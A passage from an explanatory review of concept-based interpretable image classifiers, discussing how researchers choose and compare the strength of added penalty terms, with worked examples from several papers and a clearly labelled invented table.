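Nearly every row also comes from the paper that introduced the method. These papers usually report a penalty strength that worked well, so the table shows how much accuracy a model loses with a well-chosen penalty. Tests by other researchers can be much less favourable. On CUB, SL-CBM beat both rival concept models in the original paper's experiments but fell far below an ordinary bottleneck in those of Yan and colleagues.

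### Does a trade-off exist?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to develop concept whitening, has argued since 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. On tables of meaningful measurements, such as medical or criminal records, simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Her more general argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost equally accurate on a task. If this set is large, it probably includes some understandable models. Understandable models also make errors in the data easier to find, and correcting these can raise accuracy.

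The results of Feng and colleagues support the premise that many good models exist, and the table shows enough gains to refute the claim that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. But a large set of accurate models need not contain one with the property a researcher wants. For example, ten bottleneck models can weigh their concepts differently and all leak. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues could identify far fewer birds from their visible attributes than bottleneck models usually do, so restricting a model to those attributes would probably reduce accuracy far more than any penalty in the table does.

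The clear drops in accuracy mostly occur where a penalty removes information the classifier could use. Antognini and Faltings kept their excerpts from clustering around the most informative passage of a review. BotCL's quantisation term removes the values between 0 and 1. The leakage loss removes label information directly. Accuracy gains are more common where data are scarce, the domain is new, or the penalty adds knowledge from annotations or a pre-trained model.

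Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping, since an ordinary test set shares the accidental patterns of the training set, and a network that stops using them scores lower on it. LCRReg, for instance, lost accuracy only on the retinal collection that supplied its training images. Ross and colleagues' unpenalised digit network would have looked nearly perfect if the grey squares in the test images had still matched the digits.

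## How is the strength of a penalty chosen?

Each accuracy change in the previous section depends on the λ that the researchers chose, and values from other papers are a poor guide to choosing λ. Wang and colleagues multiply BotCL's consistency penalty by 0.01, while SL-CBM multiplies its concept loss by 10,000. The two losses have different scales, so these multipliers don't make the second term a million times stronger.

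### Why published strengths cannot be compared

Some of the differences are only notation. Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Concept-Based Models*, train one concept model across several institutions, such as hospitals, that do not share their data. The loss at each institution is

γ × (sum of the concept losses) + (1 − γ) × (task loss),

with γ = 0.8. Shi and colleagues put their number on the task loss instead and set it to 0.2. Both choices give the concept loss four times the weight of the task loss, which is λ = 4 in the usual form L_task + λP.

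Unlike an average, a sum also grows with the number of concepts. In the federated model, the sum covers only the concepts that an institution has annotated. If each concept has a loss of 0.3, the weighted concept loss is 1.2 at an institution with five annotated concepts and 12 at one with 50. The same γ therefore gives the concept loss more influence on training at institutions with more annotated concepts.

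The size of the concept loss also depends on the dataset, even when the formula stays the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the negative log-probability of an image's whole list of concept labels as its concept loss. On test images, this loss averages 1.2 for CUB, 33 for CIFAR-10 and 225 for CIFAR-100. With λ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the concept loss is 39 times as large as the task loss of 0.85. Averaging over the 143 concepts would reduce the concept loss to 0.23, and λ would then have to be 143 to have the same effect.

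*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) has the widest range of strengths. An out-of-distribution detector scores each image and rejects images that look unlike the training data. One of the paper's penalties is the squared difference between the detector's score for the original features and its score for features rebuilt from the concepts. Choi and colleagues set the strength of this penalty according to the size of the squared difference, and for five detectors they used 0.1, 1, 10, a million and 100 million. For example, if one detector's two scores typically differ by 0.1, a strength of 10 makes the penalty 0.1, but if another's differ by 0.00003, it takes a strength of 100 million to make the penalty about as large.

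### Comparing gradients

The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its effect on training, because training follows gradients. Adding a constant 1,000 to a penalty makes it much larger but doesn't change training. Similarly, part of the concept loss of 33 on CIFAR-10 probably comes from errors in the automatic concept labels, which no network could predict.

A better measure of a penalty's force is the ratio

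r = λ‖∇P‖/‖∇T‖,

where ∇T and ∇P are the gradients of the task loss and the penalty with respect to the network's weights. Suppose the task gradient has length 2, and the gradient of a penalty summed over 100 concepts has length 50. With λ = 0.01, r is 0.25. If the researcher averages the penalty instead, its gradient has length 0.5, and λ = 1 gives the same 0.25. The two strengths differ by a factor of 100, but the training is identical.

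The ratio also has a direct meaning. A small gradient step of size η changes the task loss by approximately

−η‖∇T‖²(1 + r cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in opposite directions, cos θ is −1 and a penalty with r = 0.25 slows progress on the task by a quarter. If they are perpendicular, the penalty doesn't slow it at all. As long as r is below 1, the task loss still falls. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales the step for each weight, so the formula is then only a guide.

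Comparing penalties by r is more informative early in training, at the same weights, than at a minimum. At an exact minimum of the combined loss, the two gradients cancel, so r is 1 for every positive λ. At a minimum of the task loss alone, ∇T is zero and r is infinite. The comparison should cover only the layers that both losses affect, because the ratio is not useful in the others.

### Grid search and the Pareto front

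Researchers usually choose λ by grid search. They pick values spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, train a network with each, and compare the networks on validation images not used in training. They use the test images only after making the final choice.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of settings. The grid in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* has three values each for the number of latent classes, the concept strength and a further loss, two learning rates and five dropout rates, or 270 combinations. Testing five strengths for each of BotCL's four added terms would require 625. Wang and colleagues instead varied one term at a time, which takes fewer training runs but can miss settings that work only together. The search may also need repeating for a new backbone, as with SL-CBM, or for a new task, as with the gated concept layers.

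Results for the latent-class model show why the measure used to choose the penalty strength matters. The model groups images by their typical combinations of concepts, so when a user corrects one concept, it also updates the related ones. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last column gives task accuracy averaged across different numbers of corrected concepts, with the most uncertain concepts corrected first.

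| λ | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Calibration error of concepts | Accuracy with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.97 | 86.11 | 1.73 | 85.13 |
| 0.3 | 74.19 | 86.45 | 1.08 | 84.87 |
| 1 | 71.24 | 86.48 | 0.97 | 84.48 |
| 3 | 69.26 | 86.40 | 1.03 | 84.16 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 3 lowers task accuracy by 5.7 points, while concept accuracy changes by less than 0.4 points. The calibration error, which is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, falls considerably between 0.1 and 0.3 and little after that. The paper recommends a value between 0.1 and 0.3.

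Its main experiments apparently used a different value. The stated rule was to choose the setting with the highest task accuracy on the validation images, which should favour 0.1. But the main CIFAR-10 result, 71.47% task accuracy and 86.47% concept accuracy, matches the row for λ = 1. The comparison with other models therefore probably understates how accurate the latent-class model can be on this dataset.

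A Pareto front compares settings on several measures without combining them into one number. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For task and concept accuracy, the strengths 0.1, 0.3 and 1 are on the front. The strength 3 is not, because a strength of 1 gives higher accuracy on both. The researcher must still choose among the settings on the front by deciding how much task accuracy to give up for higher concept accuracy.

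### A fixed accuracy tolerance

One way to choose the strength is to set a limit on the loss of accuracy and then pick the strength that gives the best concepts within that limit. Suppose a researcher has trained a classifier at five strengths and used validation data to measure its accuracy and how often people can spot the one image that does not belong to a concept. The figures in this table are invented.

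| λ | Validation accuracy (invented) | Correct answers in the odd-one-out test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 80.9 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 80.6 | 68 |
| 1 | 79.6 | 74 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 76 |

The researcher allows accuracy to be at most one percentage point lower than it is without a penalty, so the minimum is 79.4%. Every strength except λ = 10 meets this minimum, and of those, λ = 1 has the best result in the odd-one-out test. The researcher chooses λ = 1 and measures that network's accuracy once on the test images. Accuracy falls steeply between λ = 1 and λ = 10, so it might be worth trying 2 and 5 before the final choice.

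Choosing λ by accuracy alone would have selected 0.01, which scored 19 points lower on the odd-one-out test. The choice also depends on the reference accuracy. If the limit were measured from the highest accuracy in the table, 80.9%, it would be 79.9%, and the choice would be λ = 0.1. The researcher should therefore fix the tolerance and the reference before looking at the results. The validation set must also be large enough, because with only 1,000 images the standard error would be 1.3 points, more than the tolerance.

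In the real sweep above, a tolerance of one point below the best task accuracy selects λ = 0.3, which is within the range the paper recommends. Feng and colleagues used a similar limit to decide which of their jointly trained bottleneck models were accurate enough to count.

A constraint builds the limit into training. If T₀ is the task loss of a good network without the penalty and ε is the tolerance, the goal is to minimise P while keeping T ≤ T₀ + ε. Training minimises

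P + μ(T − T₀ − ε)

and adjusts μ as it goes, raising it while the task loss is above the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, while the task loss is under the limit. Dividing the expression by μ gives the usual form with λ = 1/μ, so the method searches for λ during a single run. Accuracy itself has no useful gradient, so the constraint has to use the task loss, and the researcher should check afterwards that accuracy stayed within the intended limit.

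### Changing the strength during training

Early in training, a network's concepts are close to random, and a strong penalty can push them in an arbitrary direction before they have learned anything about the task. A gradual increase avoids this. A simple schedule over the first S steps is

λ(s) = λ_max × min(1, s/S),

where s is the current step. With λ_max = 1 and S = 1,000, the strength is 0.25 after 250 steps and stays at 1 from step 1,000 onwards. Moreau and colleagues start their leakage penalty at zero for this reason. The schedule can make training more stable, but the researcher still has to choose the final strength, as well as the length of the increase.

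Automatic loss balancing is meant to set λ during training, so that nobody has to choose it. Training can't learn λ by minimising T + λP, because λ would fall to 0 whenever the penalty is positive. One common scheme therefore adds a term that grows as the weight shrinks. It minimises e⁻ˢL + s for each loss L, where s is learned. The minimum is at s = log L, which gives each loss the weight 1/L. As a penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its weight rises from 2 to 1,000, so training may put the most weight on a property that the concepts already have. The scheme also fails for losses that can be negative, such as BotCL's consistency penalty, because the expression has no minimum when L is negative.

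Another approach keeps the gradient ratio r fixed by recomputing λ = r‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖ at regular intervals. This removes the effect of units and of the number of concepts, but r still has to be chosen, and the method can't determine whether the two losses should have equal influence. λ again becomes very large when the penalty's gradient is close to zero. Choi and colleagues did a manual version of this balancing when they set the strengths for the five detectors based on the size of the terms.

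### Two sweeps over large ranges

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, search a trained image classifier for 25 concepts per class. They collect the feature vectors of many image patches in a matrix A and approximate it by UWᵀ, where U holds the concept activations, W holds the concept directions, and neither has negative entries. The loss is

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λKL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities the network computes from A and those it computes from UWᵀ. The penalty is meant to ensure that the concepts keep what the network uses for its decisions.

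Two scores measure this. Concept deletion removes the most important concepts one by one and averages the drop in accuracy. Concept insertion starts from nothing, adds the most important concepts first, and averages the accuracy reached. Higher is better for both. Bhusal and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, λ, over dozens of orders of magnitude. They report that a small penalty, such as λ = 0.00001, improved both scores on ImageNet and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. When λ was about 1,000 or higher, both scores fell sharply, and the accuracy of the reconstructed features also fell sharply on ImageNet. On four classes of CelebA, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000, with no loss of accuracy, and harm appeared only at far larger values.

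Bhusal and colleagues suggest that λ can be larger on CelebA because matching the probabilities of four classes is easier than matching those of 1,000. That can't be the whole explanation, since ImageNet classes also differed in how large λ could be. "Cassette", "chainsaw" and "church" deteriorated at λ = 1,000 and above, while "French horn" and "parachute" stayed stable at much larger values.

The paper's measurements on ImageNet also cast doubt on the benefit of the small penalty. The second row of this table shows the total absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, which can't exceed 2.

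| λ | 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.466 | 1.744 | 1.866 | 1.867 | 1.258 |
| Difference in probabilities | 0.532 | 0.713 | 0.781 | 0.769 | 1.545 | 1.579 | 1.580 | 1.364 |

The divergence is the same for every strength up to 0.00001 and higher for every larger one, so none of the strengths tested shows the penalty reducing the divergence it penalises. The divergence stays flat at low strengths because the penalty is too small to affect when the search stops. At λ = 0.00001, the penalty adds 0.000003 to the loss, and the search stops once the loss changes by less than 0.001 per step, so even removing the whole penalty would not keep the search going.

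The inequality in the previous section shows that, at exact minima, a larger λ can never increase the penalty. Here the penalty increases sixfold at larger strengths, so the search must have stopped far from the minimum. A researcher who runs a sweep should therefore record the penalty itself on the training data. If it rises with λ, the poor results come at least partly from failed training and don't measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing the property. The same caution applies to BotCL's training failures at large strengths.

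The starting point of the search may matter more than the penalty. On the class "golf", starting from a matrix decomposition instead of random values reduced the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. FACE's advantage over earlier methods could therefore come largely from how it searches. On ImageNet, for example, its deletion score was 0.891, compared with 0.752 for the next best method.

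Choi and colleagues' second penalty has a clearer drawback. It rewards concept separability, which means that the images a detector accepts have different concept activations from those it rejects. It does not compare concepts with one another, so it isn't a distinctness penalty. The table shows results for one detector, Energy, with animal photographs as the familiar images and photographs of places as the unfamiliar ones. Each kind of completeness measures how much of the original above-chance performance remains when the network uses features rebuilt from the concepts.

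| Penalties used | Classification completeness | Detection completeness | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.453 |
| Reconstruction penalties | 0.993 | 0.965 | 1.266 |
| Separability, λ = 50 | 0.987 | 0.779 | 1.920 |
| Both | 0.980 | 0.943 | 1.839 |

Adding the separability penalty to the reconstruction penalties lowers both kinds of completeness for this detector. For the other four detectors, it lowers classification completeness but raises detection completeness, so the best strength for this penalty depends on the detector. The separability scores need some caution, since they measure improvement over concepts learned without these penalties and the first row should therefore be 0.

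Choi and colleagues also varied the separability strength alone. They report that large values increased separation but reduced detection completeness and coherence, the average similarity between a concept and its closest image patches. At λ = 75, coherence fell to 0.768. The paper illustrates a concept only with patches whose similarity exceeds 0.8, so at that strength few patches qualified and users could hardly tell what the concepts meant. The loss also includes a coherence term, taken from Yeh and colleagues, with a fixed strength of 10. Coherence may have fallen partly because raising the separability strength reduced that term's relative weight.

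### Choosing without concept labels

Without concept annotations, researchers can use accuracy on validation images to rule out penalties that make the classifier far less accurate, but not to rank the remaining ones, because different concepts can give the same predictions, as in the rotated bird example.

Even with annotations, task accuracy and concept accuracy can fail to show which strength makes a model easier to correct. The latent-class model has a second strength, α, for a loss that trains the classifier on the true concepts. Between α = 0 and α = 3, task accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 71.2% and 71.6%, and concept accuracy hardly changed, but average accuracy with corrections rose from 82.8% to 84.6%.

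Another option is to choose λ by a concept score that needs no labels, such as similarity between concepts. This doesn't work if the score is the penalty itself, because with exact training the largest λ always gets the best score. Choi and colleagues' separability is both a penalty and a score, and only the other measures showed that the penalty had become too strong.

A different score can still mislead, because a search over enough settings may find one that scores well in an unintended way. The best score also tends to be too high by chance. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. With 20 settings, it will be 1.87 above. To remove this bias, the researcher has to measure the chosen setting again on new data and new training runs.

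Bhusal and colleagues chose FACE's penalty strength, λ, for each dataset partly by the deletion and insertion scores, which they also use to compare FACE with other methods. These scores measure how concepts affect the classifier, not whether a person can recognise them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested how the penalty affects human understanding, so their sweep can't show which strength makes the concepts easiest to interpret.

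It is safer to choose λ with one measure and judge the result with a different kind. For example, a researcher could choose λ by consistency on validation images, then run an odd-one-out test on new images. People's answers in that test are noisy. In the invented table, λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 differ by six points on it. With 200 answers for each value, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers for each, the standard error is 2 points.

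Researchers can measure concept quality directly on synthetic images with known concepts, but the best λ for those images may not be the best for photographs. Yeh and colleagues used strengths 100 times larger for animal photographs than for synthetic shapes. A small set of annotated photographs from the actual task would be a better guide, provided the researcher reserves some for the final evaluation.

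Fixing the penalty's strength in advance avoids overfitting it to a score. Fenoglio and colleagues keep γ at 0.8 for every dataset and model in their main experiments, but tune the learning rate, layer size and dropout for each. They examine the effect of γ in a separate sensitivity analysis. A fixed value may suit some datasets poorly, especially when the number of annotated concepts changes the balance between the losses, but it prevents any method from gaining an advantage through a more extensive search for λ.
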